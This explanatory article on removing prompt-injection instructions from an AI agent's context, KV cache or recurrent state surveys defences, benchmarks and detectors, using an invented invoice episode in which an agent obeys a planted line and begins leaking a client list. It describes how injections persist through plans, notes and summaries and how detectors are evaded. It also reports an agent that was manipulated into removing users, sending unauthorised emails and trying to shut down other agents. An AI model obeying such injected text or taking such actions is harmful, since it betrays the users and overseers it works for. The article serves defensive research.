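# Can injected instructions be removed from an AI agent's working memory while it runs?

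## What is an agent's working memory, and how do injected instructions enter it?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading their results. The tools may be an email client, a web browser, a payment service or a command line. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that the model will read, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. Attacks on agents are usually indirect, meaning that the instructions arrive inside an email, a web page, a shared file or a note that the agent saved earlier, and the attacker never addresses the agent.

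Most defences try to keep injected instructions out or to block the harmful action. A defender might also try to remove an instruction after the agent has read it, so that the agent continues its task as if the instruction had never been there. Whether this can work depends on where the agent stores what it has read. That information is held in several places at once, and the people who run agents can access only some of them.

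### The agent loop

An ordinary program, called the runtime or harness, runs the model. It puts the user's request into the context, which is the text the model receives as input. The model responds with an action, either a message or a tool call. The runtime carries out the call, appends the result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or cost.

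Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, write the loop as a pair of updates. Let c be the context and o the state of the outside world: the inbox, the calendar, the bank account. The model picks its next action from the context, a = T_LLM(c). Then both quantities change:

c becomes T_int(a, c), and o becomes T_ext(a, o).

The tool's output is added to the context c, and the action takes effect in the outside world o. Since the action depends on c, any text that reaches c can influence it, whoever wrote that text. The two updates are separate, so even a thorough edit to c doesn't change o.

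### How the instruction gets in

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example in which an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to some address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text along with everything else and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker does not need to know who the user is, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

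Injected instructions can enter an agent's working memory without any software malfunction. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker writes something where the agent will later look, such as a calendar entry, a database record or a web page, and a legitimate tool delivers it. The attacker does not control the user's request, the runtime or the system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator places at the start of the context). In *INFUSE*, a study of command-line agents, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) also planted instructions in file names, configuration files, terminal output and archives.

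An injected instruction can enter the context through something the agent reads early on and have no effect until several steps later, when the agent uses a tool that can change something. By then it is hard to tell what prompted the action. An agent about to send an email may be following the user's request or an instruction in a document it opened ten minutes earlier.

### An episode with an invoice

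Take an invented case. A user asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails and pay a caterer's invoice.

1. The agent calls the mail tool, and the runtime returns three emails. One moves a meeting and one contains the invoice. The third looks like a routine accounts notice, but one line in it instructs the reader to forward the client list to an outside address before any payment can clear.
2. The agent writes a plan: summarise the emails, send the client list for payment clearance, pay the invoice.
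3. It saves a note to its memory file, recording that payments require the client list to go to that address first.
4. It sends a short message to the address, announcing that the file is on its way.
5. It prepares to attach the client list and send it. The invoice is still unpaid.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at step five. The client list has not left the company, so that leak could still be prevented. But the agent's plan is already in the context, the note is on disk, and a stranger has received a message. The line in the third email is the injected span, the stretch of tokens (words and word fragments into which a model divides text) that carries the attacker's instruction. Everything after it in the context is the suffix, including the agent's own plan.

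### Text, internal states and stored notes

At step five, the agent's memory has three layers. The most visible layer is the text of the context, which consists of the system prompt, the request, the three emails, the plan, the tool calls and their confirmations. The runtime keeps this text and can print it.

The model does not compute with text directly. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds something to it. This running vector, one at every token position, is the residual stream. Information moves between positions through an operation called attention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, a paper on the security of cached states, give the standard formulas. At each layer the model takes the normalised vector u for the current token and multiplies it by three learned matrices:

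q = u W_Q, k = u W_K, v = u W_V.

The results are the token's query, key and value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values:

softmax(q Kᵀ / √d_k) V.

Here K and V are the stacked keys and values, and d_k is the number of entries in a key vector, used for scaling. The model applies another learned transformation to the result and adds the output to the current token's residual stream. When the agent writes "send the client list" in its plan, the third email influences those words through attention.

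A token's key and value do not change once the model has computed them, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Serving software therefore saves them in a store called the KV cache. To produce the next token, the model computes a query, key and value for only the newest token and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache, instead of recomputing them for the whole sequence.

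The cache fills in two ways. When the mail tool returns the three emails, the model processes the new text in a pass called prefill, which computes and stores keys and values for all of it before the model writes anything. The model then generates its output one token at a time, and each token adds its own key and value to the cache. The cache therefore holds the plan from step two as well as the emails, and the model computed the plan's keys and values with the injected span in its context.

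Those states contain information about more than the words of the plan. In the lowest layer, a token's key and value depend on the token and its position. From the next layer up, they also depend on information that attention has brought in from earlier text. Zhang and colleagues stress in the caching paper that the same passage can yield different cached states after different preceding text. This is one reason an instruction can still have influence after its words are gone.

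The software normally discards each residual stream vector after using it and keeps only the keys and values in the cache. Editing the cache therefore changes a stored record. An edit to the residual stream acts during computation, so an operator who wants it to influence a long stretch of generation directly has to repeat it as the model produces new tokens.

The remaining layer is stored notes: memory files, database entries and task lists that the agent writes through its tools and may read back in a later session, with a fresh context and an empty cache. The AgentSentry formalism counts persistent memory as part of the context, c, but for removal it helps to treat them separately because a note remains after the context is gone. The note from step three would enter next week's session as a tool result, in the agent's own wording and without the original email.

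### Who can change what

Four kinds of intervention are available at step five.

| Intervention | What it changes | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or rewrite text | The context that the model reads on its next call | Anyone who controls the runtime, including a customer of a closed model |
| Edit the KV cache | The stored keys and values of chosen tokens | The model's provider, or the operator of an open-weight model |
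| Steer activations | The residual stream, by adding or subtracting a fixed vector as the model computes | The model's provider, or the operator of an open-weight model |
| Roll back | Context, notes and, where possible, the outside world, all restored to a saved earlier state | Anyone who controls the runtime, as far as the outside world allows |

Deleting text and editing the cache are meant to erase the instruction. Steering normally leaves the instruction readable but is meant to make the model less likely to obey it. Rolling back can also repair some of what the agent has since written, such as the note, but none of the methods in the table can recall the message sent at step four.

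What a defender can edit depends on their access to the model. A company that uses a closed model through a programming interface sends and receives text. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentSentry for a defender in this position, who controls the runtime and can save and restore its state, substitute cleaned text and hold back a pending action, but cannot see the model's parameters or hidden states. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, and whoever serves it has the cache and the residual stream in their own machine's memory. In the INFUSE experiments, Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on a local server and reached the GPT, Claude and Gemini models through their makers' interfaces. They could in principle have edited the internal states of only the local models.

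A customer who controls only the text can still change the cache indirectly. Providers commonly keep the cache between requests and reuse it up to the first token where the new text differs from the old. If the customer deletes an injected line from the third email and resubmits the rest, the server recomputes the cached states of everything after the deletion. Together, the deletion and recomputation amount to exact removal. Some newer serving systems instead reuse a passage's cached states wherever the passage appears, even if the text before it has changed, and recompute only part of them, often 10 to 20%. A customer of such a system could delete the line and still receive answers computed partly from states that the line had influenced.

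### How often agents are compromised

Researchers usually judge a defence by two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of unattacked tasks that the agent completes with the defence switched on. A low attack success rate means little without the benign utility figure, because an agent that refuses to open email would avoid every attack sent by email but fail any task that requires reading it.

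The most widely used test bed for both is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates an office workspace with email and calendar, a bank, a travel booking service and the chat program Slack. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task and hides the attacker's text where untrusted content would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. A fixed program then inspects the final state of the simulated environment to see, for example, whether money was transferred or a message was sent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a further check, which is to give the agent the attacker's task openly, as a user's request. If the agent cannot do the task even then, its failure to do it under attack is not evidence that it resisted the injection.

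Studies define a successful attack differently, which matters for removal. Suppose the invoice episode stops after step three, with a plan and a note but no message. The attack has failed by AgentSentry's criterion, because the agent has taken no unauthorised action in the outside world. INFUSE uses a language model as judge, with a looser rule that counts an agent as compromised if the injected text influences a decision, but not if the agent merely notices or quotes the text. That judge should mark the same episode as compromised. A program that checks only whether the client list was sent would not report a successful attack even at step five.

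INFUSE is the broadest recent measurement. Nguyen and colleagues gave 19 models 40 long command-line tasks inside sealed containers, combined them with 56 attack scenarios, and collected 41,824 attacked runs, of which 26,220 had no defence in place. Averaged over the models, the undefended attack success rate was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to automatic checks for traces such as stolen files. Rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, but the lowest, Claude Sonnet 4.6's, came from runs that a cost limit had cut short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, but a user might notice little because the model finished the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the injected instruction as a prerequisite of the work, much as the agent with the invoice does.

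These rates come from one simple harness, in which the agent issues a single shell command per turn. When the same team replayed 456 successful attacks in the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 (22.4%) worked again. However, the rates may be too low, because a comparison with human raters found that the single judge tends to miss compromises. The models tested are also a generation or more behind current ones.

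For newer models, the published numbers come mostly from companies with a stake in the results. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports attack success rates on office tasks of 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. The average across its original set of 21 models is 34.9%. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports much lower rates for Claude Fable 5.1, at 0.1% when the attacker has one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the rate for the most resistant model from another developer was 9.2%, and most other developers' models were between 24% and 53%. If the 0.1% rate applied to Anthropic's example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes, about one agent would obey the injected instructions.

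Gray Swan built that benchmark from attacks that people had devised against other models in public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such competition, in which participants achieved more than 8,000 successful exploits and every one of the 13 models tested was exploited. A fixed list of attacks is a weak test of how a model handles an attacker who keeps adapting. Anthropic therefore also had Fable 5.1 tested against an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same coding scenarios used in the test, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and in 12.80% once Anthropic switched on the probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. In the run without probes, all of the successes were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's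 safety filters had diverted about 64% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

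## Why is deleting the injected text not enough?

Deleting the line about the client list is not enough when the monitor raises its alarm at step five of the invoice episode, because by then the model has processed all the text after that line and written some of it itself.

### Prefix, injected span and suffix

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on erasing part of a context after a model has read it, splits the context into a prefix p, a span to erase e and a suffix s. The model has read all three in that order, and deleting e leaves p followed directly by s. In the invoice episode, p holds the system prompt, the user's request, the first two emails and the opening of the third, and e is the injected line about the client list. The suffix s holds the rest of the third email, the plan, the call that saved the note, the message to the outside address and the tools' confirmations.

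Under causal attention, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The tokens in p come before e, so their stored keys and values are the ones the model would have computed if the attacker had written nothing, and they stay valid after the deletion. But any token in s could attend to e, so its stored key and value may hold information from the injected line, even if the token is part of harmless text such as the third email's sign-off.

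Deleting the injected text also moves each later token to an earlier position. Many models encode position by rotating each key through an angle that depends on the token's position, and a server can correct the angle by rotating the stored key again. *PatchKV* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the error that remains after this correction. They edited the middle of long contexts in three models, then compared the stored keys and values for the text after the edit with those from a fresh pass over the edited context. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The old values scored 0.68 to 0.75 near the edit and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the context. Rotation raised the scores of the keys nearest the edit to 0.90 to 0.94, but it can't correct the values because they don't encode position by rotation.

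Some states far from the edit matter a good deal, even though they look almost clean. When Yang and colleagues recomputed only the states near the edit, the three models continued exactly as they would have from a fresh cache in 81%, 86% and 87% of cases. When they also recomputed a few blocks that had received the most attention, most of them deep in the suffix, the rates rose to 95%, 97% and 97%. Recomputing the same number of blocks chosen at random, or close to the edit, brought no consistent gain. The edits were ordinary revisions, not attacks, so the figures show how stale information spreads through a suffix but don't measure how long an injected instruction continues to affect the model.

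### A small calculation

A toy example with two-number vectors shows why the suffix matters. The first number stands for the user's task and the second for the attacker's instruction. The example merges the model's layers into one step and leaves out each token's attention to itself.

A benign token has the value (1, 0) and an injected token has (0, 1). A later token attends to them with weights 0.7 and 0.3, so it stores (0.7, 0.3). A query then attends to the benign, injected and later tokens with weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4:

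0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (0.7, 0.3) = (0.68, 0.32).

| What the operator does to the cache | Query's weights (benign, injected, later) | What the query gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | (0.68, 0.32) |
| Deletes the injected entry | 0.5, none, 0.5 | (0.85, 0.15) |
| Deletes the injected entry and recomputes the later token | 0.5, none, 0.5 | (1, 0) |
| Replaces the injected value with (1.6, −0.6) | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | (1, 0) |

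Of the original 0.32, 0.20 reached the query directly from the injected token and 0.12 came through the later token. Deletion removes the direct part, but the indirect part grows from 0.12 to 0.15 because attention weights must add up to one and the later token now receives a larger share. Recomputation removes the indirect part because the later token then has only the benign token to attend to. It stores (1, 0), so the query also gets (1, 0).

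The last row gives the same answer in a different way. The later token still stores (0.7, 0.3), but the new entry in the injected token's place cancels its effect. But this cancellation depends on the weights. A query with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 would get (0.97, 0.03), which would bring back a little of the attacker's influence.

### Exact and functional removal

Exact removal deletes the injected text e and recomputes the cached states of everything after it. This gives the cache the model would have built by reading p, the text before the injection, followed directly by s, the text after it. The attention computation needed to rebuild the cache grows with |s| × (|p| + |s|), where the bars denote length in tokens, so the server must reprocess nearly all of a long episode to remove a ten-word injection near its start.

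Functional removal asks for less. The stored states may differ from those that exact removal would produce, provided that the model behaves the same way. Li and colleagues state the condition in terms of probabilities. Take a request u and any response a that the model would be likely to give after exact removal. Then the edit succeeds if

P(a | edited cache, u) ≈ P(a | cache after exact removal, u).

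Their own method trains a small add-on to the model that writes replacement entries for e, much as in the last row of the table, and leaves the suffix cache unchanged. It works better than deleting the entries, but on realistic tasks it does worse than full recomputation.

Whether an edit meets the condition depends on the request. In the toy example, an edit can cancel the injection for one query but miss it for another. A model also picks its words partly at random, so one harmless continuation is weak evidence that the edit worked. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a standard for the related claim that some item in an agent's history caused a failure. Under this standard, whoever makes the claim should freeze the agent's state, remove or replace the item, and run the continuation repeatedly. Before comparing the distributions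 of outcomes, they should also set how much a restored agent can differ from the live one and still count as equivalent.

The same procedure would test functional removal. An evaluator could freeze the invoice agent at step five and make two copies, one with the edited cache and one with the cache that exact removal produces. After running each copy many times, the evaluator would compare how often each one sends the client list and how often it pays the caterer.

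### Noninterference

Computer security has had a strict version of this demand since Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference. A group of users does not interfere with user u if u sees the same outputs whether or not the group has issued any commands. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated the test with a function called purge, which strikes the group's actions from the record. In simplified notation, for every sequence of actions w,

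output(w, u) = output(purge(w), u).

The equation compares only outputs, so the machine may pass through different internal states in the two cases as long as u cannot detect the difference. Functional removal also allows this. One of Goguen and Meseguer's examples is close to prompt injection. If a set of commands for writing to a file does not interfere with u, those commands can't change what u reads from the file. If the attacker is the writer and the agent is the reader, noninterference would rule out an injection through a shared document.

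The definition does not fit language model agents well, because Goguen and Meseguer's machines are deterministic, whereas an agent can act differently in two runs on identical input. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence for agents that use tools, therefore uses a probabilistic form of noninterference as its standard, though it does not claim that the defence meets it. Under this standard, two contexts that differ only in a secret should produce outgoing data that an observer can barely tell apart.

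It also makes no sense to require that untrusted content never influence the agent. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that agents have to read outside data to make decisions. The invoice agent, for example, needs the amount and the account number from the caterer's email to pay the bill. The requirement makes sense only for e, the injected line, once someone has separated it from the useful text around it.

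Exact removal also differs from Rushby's purge in how it treats later outputs. The purge removes the unwanted actions and reruns the machine from its initial state, regenerating all its later outputs. Exact removal deletes e but keeps the words of s instead of regenerating them. The two methods give the same result only if s would have had the same words without e. That was true in Li and colleagues' experiments, because they inserted the unwanted span into existing text, but it is false for the invoice agent, which wrote its plan after reading the attacker's line.

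### What remains after recomputation

If the operator carries out exact removal at step five, every token of the plan gets a new key and value, and none of these contains anything taken directly from the deleted line. This closes the cached-state route, so e can no longer influence the model through internal states computed while e was visible.

The plan still includes sending the client list, and on its next step the model reads this as its own unfinished work. This is the written-text route, in which the injection's influence persists through plans, summaries and notes that the agent wrote after reading it. The deletion could even strengthen that influence, since the line in the third email was the only sign in the context that sending the client list was a stranger's idea.

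*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) measured this route in a setting where no cached keys or values carried over from the injected text. When coding agents fill their context window, they summarise the conversation, discard the original and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Dabirsiaghi put a forged user instruction in material that the agent would read. In five open-source agents that turn the conversation into one plain string before summarising it, the summary presented the forged line as the user's own instruction 87% to 100% of the time. A forged constraint of this kind reliably steered an agent's plan away from a file that the attacker had declared off-limits, which could hide a planted backdoor from a code review.

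Agents obeyed the planted text less reliably when it called for something dangerous. With a full context window, they executed the attacker's shell command in roughly 20% to 40% of runs. The result also depended on how agents recorded who wrote each message. In four other agents, which store the author in a separate field, the summary never attributed the forged line to the user, although the line often survived with a remark that it came from a document. The invoice agent's note has no such remark and records the attacker's demand as fact.

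A cautious operator could suspect everything the agent wrote after it read outside content. *PROVISO* (2026), a defence that tracks where an agent's information comes from, applies this rule to the agent's reasoning too. The rule would flag the plan and the note, but also a harmless summary of the meeting email, so the operator still wouldn't know which of the flagged text was actually affected.

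Exact removal leaves the note on disk, and that note can link to text the attacker can still edit. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with real accounts and tools, a participant persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for a chat server. The constitution was kept in an online document that outsiders could edit, and the agent's memory file linked to it. The participant later added instructions to the document as "holidays" with prescribed behaviour. Deleting a holiday's text from the agent's context would have left the link in place, so the agent could still have fetched whatever the document contained next.

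That agent then removed users from the server, sent unauthorised emails and tried to shut down other agents. It also shared the document with other agents, whose contexts the original agent's operator may have been unable to edit. These effects lie outside the model, as does the message that the invoice agent sent at step four. Exact removal deletes the injected text that caused that message but keeps the confirmation in s, where it is still an accurate record. Deleting the confirmation too would give the agent a false history, and it would no longer know that a stranger is expecting a file.

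### Models that keep a running state

All of this assumes a cache with a separate entry for every token. A growing number of models have such a cache in only some of their layers. These hybrid models combine ordinary attention layers with recurrent or linear-attention layers, which compress everything read so far into a matrix of fixed size. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, has three linear-attention layers for each ordinary one. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives the simplest form of the update, in which S is the running state and k and v are the current token's key and value:

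S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ.

Each token adds its own contribution to the same matrix, and the third email has no row of its own that an operator could strike out. With this simple update, someone who had kept the key and value of every injected token could at least subtract their contributions again. The update in Qwen3.8, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixChain*, describe it, has two steps:

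S̄_t = α_t S_{t−1}, then S_t = S̄_t + β_t k_t (v_t − S̄_tᵀ k_t)ᵀ.

The factor α_t shrinks the old state. The expression in brackets is the difference between the token's value and the value the state already returns for that key, and β_t sets how much of that difference to correct. A new token can therefore overwrite part of what earlier tokens stored. In *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) write the final state as a sum of every token's contribution, each transformed by the shrinking and erasing from all later tokens.

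The formula shows why subtracting what the injected tokens added to the state is not enough. The contributions of later tokens would remain, and in the upper layers the model computed those from inputs that the injected text had already influenced. The damage that the injected tokens did to older content would also remain. Suppose the state is a single number that holds 1.0 from the user's request. An injected token shrinks it to a tenth and adds 5, giving 5.1. Subtracting the 5 leaves 0.1, and after several such tokens so little of the request remains that it is lost to rounding.

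Attackers can cause this kind of loss deliberately. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested short phrases that make a recurrent state shrink quickly. Models read the abstract of a research paper, then a trigger phrase and six unrelated abstracts, and answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract. Mamba-2.8b, a purely recurrent model, lost an average of 62% of its score, on a scale where guessing earns zero. Its score was low to begin with, and the triggers that had a significant effect lowered its raw accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points. Attention-only models, including one that answered almost every question correctly, showed no comparable loss.

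The evidence for hybrids is weaker. The same plain-language triggers did not harm Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid in which seven-eighths of the blocks are recurrent, probably because its attention layers could still look up the original text. On a separate prompt injection benchmark, a combination of trigger phrases raised the success score of attacks on Jamba from 0.490 to 0.743. For attention-only Llama models, it raised the score from 0.403 to 0.510 with 8 billion parameters and lowered it with 70 billion. Le Mercier and colleagues take this as a sign that state poisoning amplifies injections. But one component of the combination, a fake completed answer, multiplied the success score by about 1.46 for both Jamba and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the recurrent layers may not explain the whole increase.

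A follow-up defence, *CLASP* (2026), detects poisoned text but does not try to repair the state. However, the lost information is missing only from the running state. As long as the runtime has the text, an operator can still achieve exact removal by restoring a copy of the state from before e and processing s again.

Exact removal takes more computation in hybrids because it depends on such copies, called checkpoints. An ordinary cache can be cut off after any token, but a recurrent state exists only for the latest position unless the server saved an earlier one. *Marconi* (2024), an early caching system for hybrids, was built around this constraint. If the last checkpoint falls well before e, the server has to recompute the end of p as well as all of s. *HiState* (2026) explains that without a checkpoint, the server must reprocess all of p even though the attention layers' entries for p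 are intact.

Servers save few checkpoints because each one is large. Wang and colleagues put one at about 75 MiB for Qwen3.8-27B and 222 MiB for Kimi K3, about as much memory as ordinary cache entries for 1,200 and 8,200 tokens, respectively. In their tests on recorded coding-agent sessions, Marconi still recomputed 49.6% of the tokens it could in principle have reused. Their own system stores mainly the differences between successive checkpoints, which makes them 31 to 56 times smaller with little loss of quality. A server could then have room to keep a checkpoint from shortly before each email or web page.

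Liu and colleagues rebuild the state without checkpoints. Their server saves a sample of the inputs to the linear-attention layers and replays the most recent ones to approximate the state, on the grounds that older inputs have mostly faded. Across three hybrid models, this kept 91.4% to 100% of the quality of full processing. To remove an injection this way, the replay would have to stop at the end of p, because the saved inputs from s were computed with e in context and replaying them would restore the attacker's influence on the state.

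*Weighted State Souping for Efficient Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) describes another design, in which models encode each chunk of a long text independently and then combine the resulting states. An operator could in principle leave the third email out of the combination, although the paper is about retrieval and not about removing attacks. The drawback is that no chunk's state can reflect what another chunk contains, and an agent often needs to relate chunks, for instance to match an invoice in one email with a change to the order in another.

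## Can the defender find exactly what to remove?

In the invoice episode, a person can see that one line of the third email is the attack. A program has to work out where that line starts and ends, in text it has never seen, and usually without knowing whether there is an attack.

The defender could instead throw away anything suspicious. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) tested a detector in *CommandSans* that stops the agent whenever a tool result looks malicious. With this detector, no attack in their AgentDojo test succeeded against GPT-4o, but benign utility fell from 69% to 7%, so the agent would rarely complete a task such as paying the caterer.

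A program that marks a span for removal can miss part of the injection and can also delete legitimate text. Recall is the share of injected tokens that it marks, and precision is the share of marked tokens that are injected. Suppose the attacker's line has 30 tokens, and the program marks 27 of them plus 9 legitimate tokens from the sentence before. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%.

### Removing whole sentences

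Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, compared two ways of removing an instruction from a document. They took about 19,000 documents from each of two question-answering datasets and inserted ordinary instructions at the start, in the middle or at the end. To train a detector, they left 40% of the documents clean.

The first method, segmentation, splits a document into sentences, runs the detector on each one and joins the sentences that pass. The second, extraction, uses a model trained to write out the injected instruction. A program then deletes the longest stretch of text that the model's output shares with the document. This only works if the model copies the instruction accurately, because a paraphrase would match just a few words.

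Segmentation removed more injections overall, but extraction did better at the end of a document, where injections are most effective. The general-purpose models and ready-made detectors that Chen and colleagues tried were poor at spotting injections, while the detectors they trained did reasonably well. Those trained detectors rarely raised false alarms on clean documents from the dataset they had learned from, but they did raise them on clean documents from other sources. This is a concern for an agent because its inbox won't look much like a question-answering dataset. The study's removal rate measures only whether the instruction is gone, so a method that deleted the entire document would get a perfect score.

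A sentence can also look suspicious because it is unrelated to the user's request. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, look for such sentences with off-the-shelf natural language inference models, which estimate whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The models need no training on attacks. The system, SONAR, scores each sentence against the user's request and nearby sentences, then deletes the ones that fit worst along with closely related neighbours. Datta and colleagues report attack success rates near zero, well below those of nine other defences, with little loss of performance on the user's task.

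Adding neighbouring sentences helps SONAR catch an injection that runs over several sentences, but it could also delete a whole paragraph because one sentence was wrongly marked. The method probably works best when the request is specific. "Summarise the morning's emails" doesn't specify what the emails should contain, so news that a meeting has moved may fit the request no better than the attacker's line.

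### Labelling single tokens

Injected text may fill only part of a sentence, and tool results often contain tables, code or file names, which have no sentences. CommandSans therefore labels each token by whether it is part of an instruction to an AI system, and deletes those that are. It deletes these instructions whether or not they are malicious, on the premise that data from a tool should not contain commands for an AI.

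Das and colleagues trained the labelling model on 4,000 harmless samples of tool use and instruction following, in which GPT-4 had marked instructions addressed to an AI but not those addressed to human readers. An extended version also learned from more than 5,000 synthetic tool results, many containing injections. The model is small, with 279 million parameters, and cannot follow instructions. This matters because an attacker can tell a more capable model to skip the injection, as the team showed with GPT-4.

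On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, the basic version cut attack success from 34.67% to 5.80%, and the extended version cut it to 3.48%. A similar model, trained on different data to recognise malicious prompts, reduced it only to 21.92%. On travel bookings, however, the basic version raised attack success from 11% to 22%, and the extended version left it at 11%. Benign utility rose for GPT-4o but fell for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 79% to 68% with the basic version and to 74% with the extended one.

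The researchers also compared the extended version's labels with GPT-4's. On AgentDojo tool results, precision was 96% and recall 91%. On text from an exercise in which people tried to beat the system, precision was 97% but recall was only 67%, so a third of the instruction tokens would have reached the agent. These leftover tokens may have no effect if the verb or the address is missing. On questions about code, however, attack success barely moved from 35.5%, because the model deleted the instruction but left the malicious code beside it.

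### Following the model's attention

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, locate injections without training anything. They give the document to a separate open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the order to "do anything you are told to do in the following context". The model generates one token, and a program reads how much attention that token pays to each token of the document. For token k, the score is

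s_k = max over layers l of (1/H) Σ_h a_k^{lh},

where a_k^{lh} is the attention that head h in layer l pays to token k, and H is the number of heads in a layer. The program smooths the scores, groups peaks that are less than ten tokens apart and deletes the highest-scoring group if its best score exceeds 0.01. It repeats this up to five times in case the attacker has planted several instructions. An injection that is good at commanding a model should also attract a lot of attention, so the most dangerous injections should be the easiest to find.

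On documents of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, PISanitizer had a precision of 80% and a recall of 90%, and reduced attack success on Llama 3.1 8B to 4% or less. It deleted an average of only 0.81 tokens from clean documents. Most of those documents contained no instructions, but an agent's tool results often do. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, PISanitizer cut attack success from 48% to 3%, but benign utility fell from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 tasks it harmed depended on a legitimate instruction in the data. One of these tasks involved a bill with instructions to pay by bank transfer to a stated account.

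The caterer's invoice contains the same kind of request. Adjusting the threshold would not solve this, because a supplier or a thief could write the same sentence. CommandSans has some protection here, since a bill normally addresses a person, not an AI, but attackers can address their text to a person too.

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a detector that uses the attention of the agent's own model as the model writes its response. It was trained on 100,000 labelled examples covering five attack methods and 300 language tasks. Rennervate combines the attention readings across heads and response tokens in two learned steps, then outputs a label for every input token, a cleaned text and an overall verdict. The verdict is "injected" only if enough consecutive tokens are flagged, which prevents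 alarms over stray tokens but could let a very short injection through. Zhong and colleagues report that Rennervate beat 15 other defences and also worked on two kinds of attack absent from its training data. Unlike PISanitizer, which a customer of a closed model can run on their own machine, Rennervate needs access to the agent's internal computations.

Injected text is harder to find in a long context, where it makes up a tiny part of the whole. In Geng and colleagues' tests on long documents, the detectors DataSentinel and AttentionTracker flagged every clean document, while Meta's Prompt Guard missed between 50% and 99% of attacks. PromptLocate, which searches a flagged document for the injected part, deleted so much clean text that accuracy on a retrieval task fell from 100% to 27% with no attack present. Geng and colleagues developed a rival method, and the tools they tested were designed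 mainly for shorter text, but an agent's context can easily grow as long as those documents. Attackers can also reword or optimise an injection until a given detector misses it.

### Do probes detect the injection or the conversation?

A linear probe is a detector that needs little extra compute because it uses vectors the model already computes. It multiplies the entries of a residual stream vector by learned weights, adds the products and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The probes that Anthropic runs on tool results also use the model's internal states.

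Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, built a detector called AEGIS from such weighted sums, using 10,000 benign and 10,000 injected samples. In each layer they choose the direction

w ∝ Σ_I⁻¹ (μ_I − μ_K),

where μ_I and μ_K are the average states for instructions and for ordinary data, and Σ_I describes how the instruction states vary. The layers then vote on whether the input contains an injection. AEGIS raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of standard benign inputs, from tasks such as spam detection and summarisation.

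The theory behind the vote assumes that layers make roughly independent mistakes. If each layer wrongly flags 10% of benign inputs and an alarm needs half the votes, the false alarm rate would be at most 4% with ten layers and 0.2% with twenty. But all the layers read from and add to the same residual stream, so if one layer wrongly flags a harmless text, others may well do the same.

A low error rate on one set of examples can also hide what a probe has learned. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (October 2026), Kale and Vishwanath showed this for probes on six open-weight models from four families. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model, covering every pairing of a user's task with an attacker's task, six styles of attack, and runs with no attack. Each probe read the model's state at the last token before the agent's reply.

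Researchers usually train such a probe only on attacked runs. The positive examples are moments when the agent has just read injected text, and the negative examples are all other moments. The two groups therefore also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers that describe only position and length. Its AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless case, was between 0.91 and 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. The real probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00.

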